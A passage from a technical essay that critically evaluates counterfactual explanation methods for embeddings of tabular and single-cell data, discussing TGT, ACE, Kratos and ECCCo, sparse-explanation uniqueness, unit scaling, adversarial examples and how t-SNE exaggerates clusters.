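So the table is better evidence about the autoencoder than about causes. For 0 → 1, TGT changes x₁ by −1.09 and gets as good a result as DBM gets by changing both x₁ and x₄ by about −1. If the autoencoder is roughly linear, x₄ must have almost no effect on the embedding. But the averaged Integrated Gradients also gave weight to x₄, which suggests that x₄ does affect the embedding. Both results could be right if the effect levels off, so that changing x₄ adds little once x₁ has changed. Moving the points by −1.03 in x₄ alone and seeing where they land would help settle this.

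A real test of causal discovery would train many autoencoders from different random starting points and count how often TGT names x₁ rather than x₄. If it named x₄ about half the time, its choice would reflect accidents of training. (When TGT does change only one of the pair, the changed points have a combination of x₁ and x₄ that never occurs in the data.)

### Larger simulations with causes and copies

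Two later papers repeat the idea with simulated cells. *ACE* introduced Adversarial Clustering Explanation, which turns a clustering of the embedding into a neural network and looks for a small change δ that makes the network assign a cell to another cluster. It minimises

||δ||₁ + λ · max(0, α + m_s(x + δ) − m_t(x + δ))

Here m_s and m_t are the network's confidence that the changed cell belongs to the starting cluster and to the target cluster. The second term falls to zero once m_t exceeds m_s by the margin α. As in TGT, the first term keeps the change small. Unlike TGT, ACE does not require the changed cells to land near real members of the target group. ACE then ranks the genes by the size of their changes.

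Lu and colleagues simulated 500 cells in five clusters and kept 220 genes. They chose 20 "causal" genes that differ strongly between clusters and 100 noise genes that do not differ. They then built 100 dependent genes, each a weighted sum of one to ten causal genes plus noise. To score a ranking, they found each cell's nearest neighbours using only the top genes and compared them with its neighbours using all 220. The score is the Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the number of shared neighbours divided by the number that appear in either list. For example, if two lists of ten share five neighbours, the distance is 1 − 5/15 = 0.67.

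On the clean data, ACE had clearly lower distances than six other methods, including that of Plumb and colleagues. With simulated measurement errors and batch effects, SHAP and another attribution method did about as well as ACE. But the score doesn't measure how well a method identifies causal genes. ACE needed fewer than 20 genes to score better than all 20 causal genes together, which Lu and colleagues attribute to dependent genes that are more informative than individual causal ones.

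In *Kratos*, Zhou, Du and Chaterji (2022) used a more direct measure. Their simulation has 20 causal genes, 20 dependent genes and 100 noise genes. For each of the five clusters, they counted how many genes of each kind appeared among the 20 top-ranked genes. The table gives the averages alongside those expected from a random choice of 20 genes.

| Method | Causal | Dependent | Noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
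| Kratos | 9.0 | 10.8 | 0.2 |
| ACE | 8.8 | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Random choice | 2.9 | 2.9 | 14.3 |

Both methods pick far fewer noise genes than chance would, and Kratos picks almost none. But Kratos picks dependent genes slightly more often than causal ones, so it shows no sign of distinguishing causes from their effects. Even a perfect method might not find all 20 causal genes for every cluster, because a gene counted as causal if it differed between any two clusters. Zhou and colleagues did not include TGT in this comparison. Including it would be a much harder test of the claim about causal structure than the test with four features and one copy.

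### Planted signals

Artificial data are simpler than real data, so Plumb and colleagues also altered real data in a known way. They copied one group of points, changed one or two features of the copies and added the copies to the data set as a new group. They then checked whether TGT's translation from the original group to the new one identified the altered features.

| Data set | Altered feature | Change |
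| --- | --- | --- |
| Iris | Sepal width | −0.4 |
| Boston Housing | Land zoned for large lots | +0.9 |
| Boston Housing | Tax rate | −0.5 |
| Heart Disease | Resting electrocardiogram result | −0.9 |
| Heart Disease | Exercise-induced angina | +0.6 |

Plumb and colleagues also added a random amount between −0.1 and 0.1 to each change in each copy. They ran TGT twice on the enlarged data, first with the original embedding model, which had not been trained on the copies, and then with the model retrained on the enlarged data. The retrained model often separated the copies more clearly.

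TGT identified the altered features both times and got the sizes of the alterations approximately right. Plumb and colleagues attribute the error in the sizes to the penalty, which favours small changes. The addition hardly changed the explanations between the original groups when they used the original model. After retraining, these explanations stayed generally similar, with some added noise.

This is better evidence than a plausible reading, because the answer was fixed before TGT ran. It is also unlikely to be luck, since 13 features form 78 pairs and a random guess at the two altered features of Boston Housing would be right about once in 78 attempts. The same applies to Heart Disease, whose 14 columns consist of 13 inputs and the diagnosis.

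However, Plumb and colleagues only used changes that made the copies form a distinct group on the map. They reasoned, sensibly, that TGT explains the model and so cannot explain a difference that the model doesn't show. But this means the experiment tests only one step of the analysis, explaining the groups that the map shows. Suppose someone plants 20 changes, the embedding shows five of them as new groups, and TGT explains all five correctly. TGT's success rate is then 100%, but an analyst who relies on the map would learn about only a quarter of the changes. Estimating that second figure would require reporting every change tried, including those that the map didn't show.

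The design is also very easy for DBM. The copies are identical to the originals except in the altered features, so the difference in means is exactly zero for every other feature. For the altered features, the difference is the planted change plus a value close to zero, the average of the random amounts. In a group of 50 flowers, DBM would typically estimate the change in sepal width to within about 0.01 of the true −0.4. It would recover the planted signal more accurately than TGT does, without using the model. The experiment therefore shows that TGT's use of the model and the penalty does little harm when the simple baseline is nearly perfect, but it can't show that TGT is better at finding real patterns.

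Splitting the group would be a fairer test than copying it. If the experimenter alters a random half and leaves the other half unchanged, the two halves differ by chance in every feature, as real groups do. The planted change could also involve several correlated features, since a sparse method then has to select among them.

The Heart Disease plant also produces values that no patient could have, because it adds a partly random amount to exercise-induced angina, which is recorded as yes or no. Copies with these values may be easier for a model to separate than a realistic group of new patients.

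### Marker genes in real cells

Plumb and colleagues test for real structure only on the small data sets. For the bipolar cells, they show that a 250-gene translation is faithful to the map but do not compare the 250 genes with known markers of the cell types. This comparison would be easy, because Shekhar and colleagues had already confirmed markers by staining tissue. If a cell type had ten confirmed markers, a random list of 250 out of 13,166 genes would contain 0.19 of them on average, so even two or three matches would be meaningful.

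Lu and colleagues did look at real cells, using 2,638 human blood cells and 1,838 genes to measure how well each method's top-ranked genes could identify a cluster. For each cluster, they trained a support vector machine (SVM) classifier on only those genes to separate the cluster's cells from all the others. They scored it by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen cluster member above a randomly chosen non-member. A value of 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation.

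ACE's genes were among the best by this measure, especially when the list was short, and only DESeq2 did better. DESeq2 is a statistical test that examines each gene separately and ignores the embedding, the kind of method that Plumb and colleagues and Lu and colleagues wanted to improve on. Lu and colleagues argue that ACE still has an advantage because its genes are less correlated and so less redundant.

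But a gene list can also look less redundant because it contains more noise genes, which are uncorrelated with everything. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain ACE's low correlations, since about a quarter of its top genes in their simulation were noise.

Zhou and colleagues used the same kind of SVM test to compare Kratos with the earlier methods. Their abstract reports that Kratos is 5.62% better than the method of Plumb and colleagues and 3.31% better than ACE. These are average gains in AUROC on the blood cells, using the top 1% of genes (about 18).

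AUROC measures whether a set of genes is enough to recognise a cell type, which is useful for choosing genes for staining. But it is a weak test of a translation, because the SVM receives only the names of the genes. Flipping every sign in a translation would move the changed cells away from the target but leave the ranking and the AUROC the same. AUROC also can't distinguish a gene that the model uses from a close copy that it doesn't use. In the four-feature data set, x₄ would identify the groups almost as well as x₁.

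The comparison between Kratos and TGT is also uneven, because only Kratos is trained on the cell-type labels. Zhou and colleagues replace the embedding and clustering steps with a network that predicts the labelled cell types, then rank the genes by how they affect its predictions. TGT explains an embedding trained without labels, so the 5.62% could come from the labels, the explanation method or both. It is also doubtful that the baseline in *ACE* was TGT at its best, because Lu and colleagues describe TGT as needing a linear embedding. It needs only a differentiable one, and Plumb and colleagues used a neural network.

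The labels aren't fully independent evidence. The cell types in the blood data came from clustering the cells and naming the clusters by the marker genes that differed between them, so a method that recovers those markers partly recovers the procedure that produced the labels.

Lu and colleagues also compared the 18 genes that each of seven methods ranked highest for CD4 T cells, a type of immune cell. No gene appeared in all seven lists, so a biologist shouldn't treat any one list as the set of genes that makes a CD4 T cell what it is. The disagreement doesn't prove that most of the lists are wrong, though, because many different sets of correlated genes could identify the same cells.

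Fourteen of ACE's 18 genes appeared in at least one other list. The other four were less active in CD4 cells than in other types, and separate research had found two of them, CCL5 and GZMK, to be more active in the closely related CD8 T cells. That research is outside evidence because it used different cells, but it concerns only two genes, which Lu and colleagues looked up after seeing the result. The evidence would be stronger if they had started with a list of genes known to separate CD4 from CD8 cells and counted how many ACE found.

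### Changing the genes in a laboratory

Marker genes are genes whose activity differs between cell types. A counterfactual explanation also predicts what would happen if certain genes changed. Biologists can test this most directly by turning down or switching off a chosen gene in living cells and then measuring the activity of all the others.

The test would compare two movements on the map. The predicted movement comes from editing the data: lower gene A in the record of an untreated cell, run the record through the model, and compute

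predicted shift = r(x + δ) − r(x)

Biologists call this an in silico perturbation, and some do it with large models of gene activity such as Geneformer. The observed shift is the average position of cells in which gene A has really been turned down, minus the average position of untreated cells. If the shift produced by editing a record agrees with the observed shift for many genes, the model's response to edits is a reasonable guide to what happens in real cells.

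Changing a feature in a cell's record and changing it in the real cell can move the cell differently on the map, even when the explanation is perfectly faithful to the model, because the real cell's other features may change in response. In the four-feature data set, lowering x₁ by 1 in the record moves a point by 0.706 on the PCA map. Lowering x₁ by 1 in the process that generates the data also lowers x₄ by 1, so the point moves by 1.415, about twice as far.

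Agreement on the map isn't quite enough, either. Lowering x₄ by 2 in that process would leave x₁ unchanged and still move the point by about 1.42, to the target. On the map, the intervention would appear to have turned one kind of item into the other, but comparing all four features with those of real members of the target group would show that it had not. A laboratory test should therefore compare the whole gene profile as well as the position.

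The evaluation also needs a simple baseline, because different interventions can have similar effects. For example, many interventions might stress cells and so push them in the same direction on the map. Suppose turning down genes A, B and C moves cells by (1.0, 0.2), (0.9, 0.1) and (1.1, 0.3), and the model predicts (0.8, −0.1) for gene C. The cosine similarity between this prediction and the true shift is 0.92, where 1 means that the two shifts point in exactly the same direction. The average of the shifts for A and B, (0.95, 0.15), has a higher similarity of 0.99, even though it contains no information about gene C. A model has learned something specific about a gene only if it predicts that gene's effect better than the average effect of the other genes does. A prediction of no change is also worth reporting as a baseline, since some genes may have almost no effect when turned down.

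Short explanations are much easier to test this way. A laboratory could plausibly alter four genes, one at a time and then together, and check each step. An explanation that involves 250 genes could only be tested in parts, because adjusting that many in the same cell, each by a specified amount, is far beyond an ordinary experiment.

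## Why can a sparse and faithful explanation still mislead?

A laboratory testing a four-gene explanation from TGT would alter those four genes. But the explanation could mislead the laboratory even if its correctness and coverage are perfect. TGT returns only one list, and a different four genes might account for the map equally well. The edited records might also describe cells that could not exist, and the model's response to such records is a poor guide to real cells.

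### Many explanations with the same score

In a linear map r(x) = Ax, each column of A is the movement on the map when one feature rises by one unit. On a two-dimensional map, changing any two features whose columns are not parallel can exactly close the gap between the average positions of two groups. The 13 features of the Boston Housing data form 13 × 12 / 2 = 78 pairs, so a linear map of the data can have up to 78 two-feature explanations with identical scores. One might use the tax rate and the highways, and another the zoning and the river. There are fewer than 78 if some columns are parallel, or if one feature closes the gap alone, because the 12 pairs that contain it then give the same explanation. A linear map of the 13,166 genes could have about 87 million two-feature explanations.

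### When is a sparse explanation unique?

Compressed sensing has an exact condition for uniqueness, based on the spark of A. This is the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning that some combination of them adds up to zero without every weight being zero. According to *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026), every gap has at most one k-sparse explanation if and only if

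2k < spark(A)

To prove this, suppose δ and δ′ are different k-sparse explanations of the same gap. Then A(δ − δ′) = 0, and δ − δ′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, so some set of at most 2k columns of A is linearly dependent. This is impossible if the spark is larger than 2k. Conversely, if some set of at most 2k columns is dependent, we can split the combination that adds up to zero into two parts of at most k columns each. Moving one part to the other side of the equation gives two different k-sparse changes with the same effect.

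The spark of a matrix with m rows is at most m + 1 (*Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing*, 2012), because any m + 1 vectors in m dimensions are linearly dependent. For a two-dimensional map, the uniqueness condition is therefore at best 2k < 3, so only one-feature explanations can be guaranteed unique, and only if no two columns are parallel. Such explanations are rare, because a single feature can close the gap only if its column lies exactly along the gap. A linear map needs at least 10 dimensions to guarantee that a five-feature explanation is unique, and at least 500 for an explanation with 250 genes.

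The uniqueness condition is easy to check in two dimensions, where we only need to look for zero or parallel columns. According to *Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012), finding the spark generally takes a combinatorial search. Donoho and Elad (2003) point out that finding the sparsest explanation does too, in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, one of the papers the condition comes from.

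The condition covers the worst case, and typical cases can be better when m is larger. *Spark Level Sparsity and the ℓ1 Tail Minimization* (2016) considers matrices in which any m columns are independent. For these matrices, almost every change to fewer than m features has an effect that no other change to as few features can produce. A ten-dimensional map could therefore usually identify a change to nine features, but it is guaranteed to identify only changes to five or fewer.

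But this result assumes that a sparse change produced the gap. Two real groups of cells probably differ at least slightly in every gene, so the gap between them can point in any direction. An exact explanation then normally needs m features, and almost any set of m features gives one.

### A change of units can change the answer

TGT's penalty on the sum of absolute changes breaks ties among these explanations. For example, a linear map A with four features could have the rows (1, 0, 1, 2) and (0, 1, 1, 1), and the gap could be (2, 1). The six pairs of features then give four different explanations, because the three pairs that contain feature 4 all reduce to feature 4 alone.

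| Features changed | Translation | Penalty | Penalty after the change of units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 10 |
| 1 and 3 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, −1, 2, 0) | 3 | 3 |

With a small λ, the penalty selects feature 4. Suppose feature 4 is a length, recorded in millimetres instead of centimetres. Its values become ten times as large, and dividing the fourth column of A by ten, to (0.2, 0.1), keeps every point in the same place on the map. Closing the gap with feature 4 now takes a change of 10, so the penalty selects features 1 and 3 instead. Apart from the unit, the data are the same as before, as are the map and the scores of all four explanations. Multiplying feature 4 by any factor greater than 2 would have the same effect.

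The new units can also make a short explanation seem impossible. If (1, 0, 1, 0) is cut to one entry, it moves the group by (1, 0) or (1, 1) instead of (2, 1). A reader might then conclude from the score at k = 1 that one feature isn't enough, although feature 4 alone still closes the gap.

The usual remedy is to put all features on a common scale, for example by dividing each one by its standard deviation. An influential early counterfactual method, by Wachter and colleagues (2017), used the median absolute deviation instead, as Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) mention in *Counterfactual Training*. But if a gene is measured as zero in more than half of the cells, which is common in single-cell data, its median absolute deviation is also zero and can't be used as a divisor.

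Choosing a common scale means deciding which changes count as equally large, so no scale is neutral. A reasonable precaution is to run TGT on the same model under two or three defensible scalings and put more trust in the genes that appear every time.

### What nonlinearity and consistency add

A neural network can rule out some of these alternatives because the same translation moves different cells by different amounts in the embedding. The one-dimensional map r(x) = x₁ + x₂² gives an example. The starting group has members (0, 0) and (0, 2), so its average member is (0, 1). The target group's members lie at 2, 3 and 7 on the map, with an average of 4. The translations (3, 0) and (0, 1) both move the starting group's average member to exactly 4.

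Applying (3, 0) to the individual members gives positions 3 and 7, which match two of the target's members. The other translation gives 1 and 9, neither of which is close to a target member. With a tolerance of 0.25, correctness is 2/2 for the first translation and 0/2 for the second, so the first explanation is better. Correctness can distinguish the two explanations here because the map is curved, which it could not do on a linear map.

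TGT's search ignores this information because its loss depends only on the average member. Both translations fit equally well by that measure, and the penalty is lower for (0, 1), the one that fails. Plumb and colleagues choose λ by correctness, which uses some of the information, but only to choose among solutions the search has already found. A loss computed over all members, or a random sample of them, would use the information directly.

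When the map is linear, requiring explanations to agree across groups doesn't rule out any exact explanation. If δᵢ and δⱼ close the gaps from the reference group to groups i and j, then δⱼ − δᵢ closes the gap from i to j.

Consistency changes the total penalty and stops the explanations from contradicting one another, but it can't identify which feature really separates the groups. Suppose r(x) = x₁ + x₂, and groups 1 and 2 lie 1 and 2 units from group 0. Separate searches might return (1, 0) for 0 → 1 and (0, 2) for 0 → 2. The translation 1 → 2 would then be (−1, 2), and the three penalties would sum to 6. Using feature 1 throughout gives a sum of 4, so TGT would avoid the mixture. But using feature 2 throughout also gives 4, and so does using feature 1 for 0 → 1 and feature 2 for 1 → 2.

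### Asking for several explanations

If many explanations fit, one option is to show the analyst several. Artelt, Schulz and Hammer (2022), in *Why Here and Not There?*, do this for single points on a map. Their method finds a sparse change that would move a point to a requested position, then repeatedly bans the features already used and searches again, so the explanations have no features in common. They use the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many explanations are valid.

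One of their experiments shows that a faithful explanation can easily name the wrong features. They shifted three randomly chosen features of a data point by a constant and recorded where the altered point landed on the map. They then generated three explanations of how the original point could move there, and counted how many of the three altered features appeared in at least one explanation.

The table shows the results for PCA and an autoencoder. The fourth column is three times the published average explanation length, because the explanations almost never overlapped. It is also the share of altered features one would expect to find by picking that many features at random.

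| Map | Data | Average distance from the requested position | Share of all features used | Share of altered features found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PCA | Diabetes | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| PCA | Breast cancer | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| PCA | Artificial | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Autoencoder | Diabetes | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Autoencoder | Breast cancer | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Autoencoder | Artificial | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

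On the PCA map of the breast cancer data, the explanations reached the requested position almost exactly but missed more than half of the features that had changed. On the autoencoder maps, they found the changed features about as often as a random choice would. Some of the autoencoder explanations may also have missed the requested position, but this is hard to judge without knowing the scale of those maps. Artelt and colleagues report the low figures as a drop in recall and don't compare them with chance.

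Banning features also misses some alternatives. In the four-feature example, the first search returns feature 4 and the second returns features 1 and 3. That leaves only feature 2, which can't close the gap alone, so the search never finds the explanation that uses features 1 and 2 or the one that uses features 2 and 3.

Banning one feature at a time is more useful, because it shows whether other features can replace the banned one. If the score barely falls when TGT can't use a gene, that gene is replaceable, and if the score falls sharply, every good explanation of that length probably includes the gene. In the four-feature example, no feature is necessary, because banning any one of them still leaves an exact two-feature explanation. For the bipolar cells, one could also ban all 250 genes in an explanation and search again. If a second list of 250 scored about as well, it would be wrong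 to call the first list the key differences between the cell types.

### Changed points that resemble no data

Even a unique explanation can depend on how the model treats points that never occur. In the artificial data set where x₄ is a slightly noisy copy of x₁, TGT's translation from Group 0 to Group 1 changes x₁ by −1.09 and leaves x₄ alone. A point that started with both features near 1 ends with x₁ near −0.09 and x₄ still near 1. If the 0.05 in the definition of x₄ is a standard deviation, the new difference between the two features is about 22 standard deviations from normal. (If it is a variance, the figure is about 5.)

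Keeping every feature within its observed range would not prevent this, because −0.09 is an ordinary value for x₁ and 1 is an ordinary value for x₄, and only their combination is impossible. DBM avoids the problem here by changing both features by about the same amount, but its explanation is longer.

Sparsity generally conflicts with realism because correlated features change together in real data, and a sparse translation changes only some of them. In the earlier example of a linear map with weights 1, 2 and 1, two groups differed by 1 in each of three genes, so their average profiles were √3 apart. TGT's best explanation, (0, 2, 0), closes the entire gap in the map's output, but the average profiles then differ by 1, −1 and 1, which is still a distance of √3.

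Allowing only real data points as counterfactuals guarantees that they are realistic. Artelt and colleagues compared their sparse method with one that has this restriction. On the PCA maps, the restricted method's explanations changed 55% to 67% of the features on average, compared with 15% to 21% for the sparse method.

### The link to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often imperceptibly, to make a model give a wrong output. Searching for one closely resembles searching for a counterfactual, since both look for a small change that has a large effect on the model. *Counterfactual Training* cites one analysis that treats adversarial examples as the counterfactuals for which the new output is wrong, and another that proves the two equivalent under certain conditions. In a map of cells, an adversarial example would be a cell edited so that it is still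 recognisably of its original type but the model places it among cells of another type.

TGT's penalty doesn't prevent this. On a linear map, it favours the features that move a point farthest per unit of change, and an attacker who wants to alter few features would choose the same ones. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues, 2023) reports that one existing counterfactual method uses an attack algorithm for its search.

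Plumb and colleagues note that an adversarial example is technically a counterfactual explanation, but that it usually looks like random noise and so reveals little about the patterns the model has learned. They require TGT's explanations to be symmetrical and transitive among all groups, a design they chose as a prior (an assumption built in beforehand) to prevent such results.

The reply is partly right, because noise that happens to fool the model about one cell will often fail on another, so a translation that works for a thousand cells is less likely to be an accident. But that protection comes from scoring the whole group, and consistency adds little to it. On a linear map, consistency rules out no exact translation, however unrealistic the changed points are. The translations for the artificial data set were also consistent by construction, and they still separated x₁ from its copy.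 To measure how much consistency helps, one could run TGT with and without it and compare how unusual the changed points are.

### Four checks on the changed points

The simplest check is to measure the distance, in the original features, from each changed point to the nearest real member of the target group, and compare it with the same distances between real members. Altmeyer and colleagues instead average the distance over all members, so that a single outlier can't make a counterfactual look realistic. The nearest member works better here because the average can miss gaps between members. If a group has members at 10 and 14, a changed point in the gap at 12 has an average distance of 2, but so does the real member at 10.

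When there are thousands of genes, a wrong value in one of them barely changes the distance between cells. If 10,000 genes vary independently with a variance of 1, the squared distance between two typical cells is about 20,000. An edit that puts one gene five standard deviations from its proper value adds about 25, which is too little to notice. It helps to look separately at the edited genes and the genes that correlate with them.

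Density is another indicator. *FCx* uses the Local Outlier Factor, which compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a value far above 1 marks an outlier. *FCx* computes the factor in the compressed space of an autoencoder, because density is easier to estimate in few dimensions. The map being explained is unsuitable for checking a translation, because a correct translation puts the changed points among the target group's members there by design. The changed points must also be compared with real points. *FCx* compares the counterfactuals with each other, but a translation preserves all distances within a group, so this would give the same values before and after the change.

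Reconstruction error is good at detecting edits that break a relationship between features, because an autoencoder can restore a point accurately only if the point follows the patterns in the training data. For example, a linear autoencoder that has learned that x₄ equals x₁ would restore (−0.09, 1) as about (0.46, 0.46), with a squared error of about 0.6. The error for a real point would be about 0.001, again taking 0.05 as a standard deviation.

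The last check is to train the embedding model several times, keep the same points in each group, and apply the same translation to every version. Real data constrain a model only where they exist, so models that agree on all real points can still disagree about edited ones. The table shows this for three one-dimensional models that would be nearly indistinguishable on the artificial data. The starting point has x₁ = x₄ = 1.

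| Model | Before the change | After TGT's change | After DBM's change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| r(x) = x₁ | 1 | −0.09 | −0.02 |
| r(x) = x₄ | 1 | 1 | −0.03 |
| r(x) = (x₁ + x₄) / 2 | 1 | 0.46 | −0.03 |

TGT's translation works for the first model only, while DBM's works for all three. Testing the same translation on all three models is stricter than retraining the model and running TGT again, which is what Plumb and colleagues did when they found their explanations generally stable. A second run can return the same features just because the same penalty breaks the tie the same way. A network can rotate or flip its map when retrained, so one should measure success by where the target group lies in each version.

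An explanation that fails these checks may still be worth keeping if the reader can see what usually accompanies each change. For the artificial data, one could report that x₁ falls by 1.09, and that x₄ falls by 1.03 between the real groups.

### Faithful and plausible are different goals

Researchers call a counterfactual plausible if it looks like real data from the target class. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) explains that some use the word instead for explanations that satisfy people. The readings of the Heart Disease explanations were plausible in this second sense, because they convinced knowledgeable people even though the labels were almost certainly reversed.

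Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it could have come from the distribution of real data in the target class, and faithful if it could have come from the distribution the model has learned for that class. If the model has learned the data well, the two distributions are nearly the same.

This idea of faithfulness is more demanding than correctness and coverage, which measure only where the model places a changed point. Altmeyer and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean agreement with the model's output, and they show why it isn't enough. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. One result looked almost identical to the original 9, another looked like an adversarial example, and the third looked like a 7. The network was highly confident that each was a 7, so fidelity could not distinguish them.

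The paper introducing ECCCo, a method for finding counterfactuals, measures faithfulness by generating inputs that the classifier scores highly for the target class. The procedure starts with random inputs and repeatedly adjusts them to raise the score, adding some noise at each step. The farther a counterfactual lies from these generated inputs, the less faithful it is. Its plausibility depends instead on how close it lies to real members of the class. ECCCo looks for counterfactuals that the classifier scores highly and is certain about.

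The table shows their results on the California Housing data; lower values are better. REVISE searches using a separate generative model of the data, while the method of Wachter and colleagues just keeps the change small.

| Model explained | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
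| Ordinary networks | Wachter | 4.04 | 1.13 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Networks also trained to model the data | Wachter | 1.71 | 0.99 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE gives by far the most realistic counterfactuals, but they are hardly more faithful than Wachter's. Much of their realism comes from the separate generative model, so they could make the networks look better than they are. ECCCo's counterfactuals are the most faithful and the least realistic, which suggests that the networks represent the data poorly. For the networks that also learned to model the data, ECCCo and REVISE give nearly the same results.

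The pattern is convincing, but the evidence that ECCCo is more faithful is weaker than the ranking suggests. ECCCo beats Wachter's method by only 9% on the ordinary networks, and the faithfulness measure favours ECCCo because both are based on finding inputs that the classifier scores highly.

An embedding model has no class scores, but one that includes a decoder, as scvis does, allows a similar test. The decoder turns a position on the map back into a typical cell profile. One could decode positions throughout the target group and measure how far the changed cells are from the resulting profiles. A large distance would mean that the explanation is unfaithful in the stricter sense, even with perfect correctness. Comparing the changed cells with real cells would test plausibility separately.

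Both problems also occur in work on images. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) warns that counterfactual methods for images often produce explanations that don't match the model's decision logic, and cites an argument for putting faithfulness before plausibility. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) instead makes plausibility part of fidelity, but adds that even a realistic change can exploit a local quirk that doesn't reflect the model's behaviour elsewhere. Group explanations should be less vulnerable to such quirks if the method checks every member, though TGT's search could still exploit one at the average point.

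A newer approach changes the model instead of the explanation method. *Counterfactual Training* generates counterfactuals while a classifier is being trained and penalises the classifier when it scores them differently from real members of the target class. It also reuses unfinished counterfactuals, whose changes are still small, as adversarial examples to make the classifier resistant to such changes.

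Compared with ordinary training, this reduced the average distance between counterfactuals and real target data by 59% on an artificial data set of concentric circles. The reduction was only 10% to 11% on three of the four real tabular data sets, and there was no clear effect on the fourth. The paper also compares whole sets of counterfactuals with real data using maximum mean discrepancy, which seems a natural choice for groups. By that measure, the reductions on the four tabular data sets were larger, at 25% to 63%, but the result for images of digits was too uncertain to interpret (−70%, with a standard error of 218).

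The reason may be the kernel's width, which is fixed at 0.5. When inputs have many features, almost every pair of points is so far apart that the kernel is practically zero. The terms in the formula then vanish, so the discrepancy is close to zero even for unrealistic points. With thousands of genes, a kernel this narrow would make any translation look plausible, so the width has to grow with the typical distance between cells.

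Counterfactual training applies to classifiers, and adapting it to embeddings would require a new objective. Retraining would also produce a new map, possibly with different groups, so it could not fix an explanation of a map that biologists already use.

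## Are the groups real, or did the embedding create them?

Every check so far has assumed that the groups are real. Suppose instead that the data contain no groups. There are 1,000 items with ten features, and each feature value is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The points form one round cloud, densest in the middle. The embedding model keeps only the first feature, r(x) = x₁, and an analyst splits the map at the median and labels the halves A and B.

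The halves average about −0.8 and 0.8 in feature 1, so DBM is 1.6 in that feature and close to zero in the other nine. Adding 1.6 to feature 1 moves 89% of A past the cut into B's range. The other 11% start below −1.6, so they don't reach it. With a tolerance of 0.25, correctness and coverage are both about 96%, compared with 38% if the points are left unchanged.

This explanation is as short as possible and faithful to the model, but the groups are arbitrary, and so is the sparsity. If the map had shown the sum of features 1 and 2, the same cut would have given a DBM of 1.13 in each. If it had shown the sum of all ten features, the DBM would have been 0.5 in each.

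In a second data set, used for comparison, feature 1 does have two groups. They are normally distributed with means of −0.8 and 0.8, and each has a standard deviation of 0.6.

| Feature 1 | One cloud, cut in half | Two real groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall variance | 1 | 1 |
| Difference between group averages | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Density at the group averages | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Density at the cut | 0.40 | 0.27 |
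| Share of points within 0.2 of the cut | 16% | 11% |

TGT would return the same translation for both data sets, because its loss depends only on the model and the group averages. The data sets differ in their density at the boundary, which dips between real groups but peaks in the single cloud. It is better to look for this dip in the original features than on the map, because some embedding methods produce a dip on the map whether or not the data have one.

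### How t-SNE exaggerates clusters

t-SNE starts by turning the distances between data points into affinities. The affinity of point i for point j is

exp(−d²ᵢⱼ / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−d²ᵢₖ / 2σᵢ²)

where the width σᵢ depends on a setting called the perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours that count. The algorithm then arranges points on the map so that their affinities there match these as well as possible.

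Adding a constant C to every squared distance does not change the value of this formula, because the factor exp(−C / 2σᵢ²) appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, and cancels. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) bases its main results on this property. Suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 3 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 9. Adding 99 to both gives 100 and 108. The distances are then 10 and 10.39, so the clusters have nearly vanished, but t-SNE draws the same map.

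Bergam and colleagues measure separation with the silhouette score. For each point, it takes the average distance to the nearest other cluster minus the average distance within the point's own cluster, and divides by the larger of the two. In the example, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.04. They prove that for any data set with a defined score and any factor between 0 and 1, there is an "impostor" data set whose score is the original's multiplied by that factor. t-SNE has exactly the same possible maps (those where the algorithm's gradient is zero) for both data sets at every perplexity. So even a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 is compatible with any degree of separation in the data.

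They also built an impostor for a real data set of 2,638 blood cells. The impostor keeps the ranking of all the distances, so each cell has the same nearest neighbours, but its clusters are much weaker. The t-SNE maps of the two data sets are nearly indistinguishable. The impostor does contain the clusters its map shows, but the map doesn't show how weak they are.

t-SNE can come close to inventing groups, because it can produce any of its possible maps from points that are almost exactly equidistant. Bergam and colleagues started with 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and obtained strikingly different maps. They chose these changes deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often random noise would have the same effect. But the setting is plausible, because distances in data with very many features tend to become nearly equal.

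Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the data. However, a clustered map doesn't imply that the data contain well-separated clusters.

t-SNE can also hide structure. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two normal clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall mean, after which the clusters on the map disappeared. With that many dimensions, the mean is closer to most points than any member of their own cluster is, so it becomes almost everyone's nearest neighbour.

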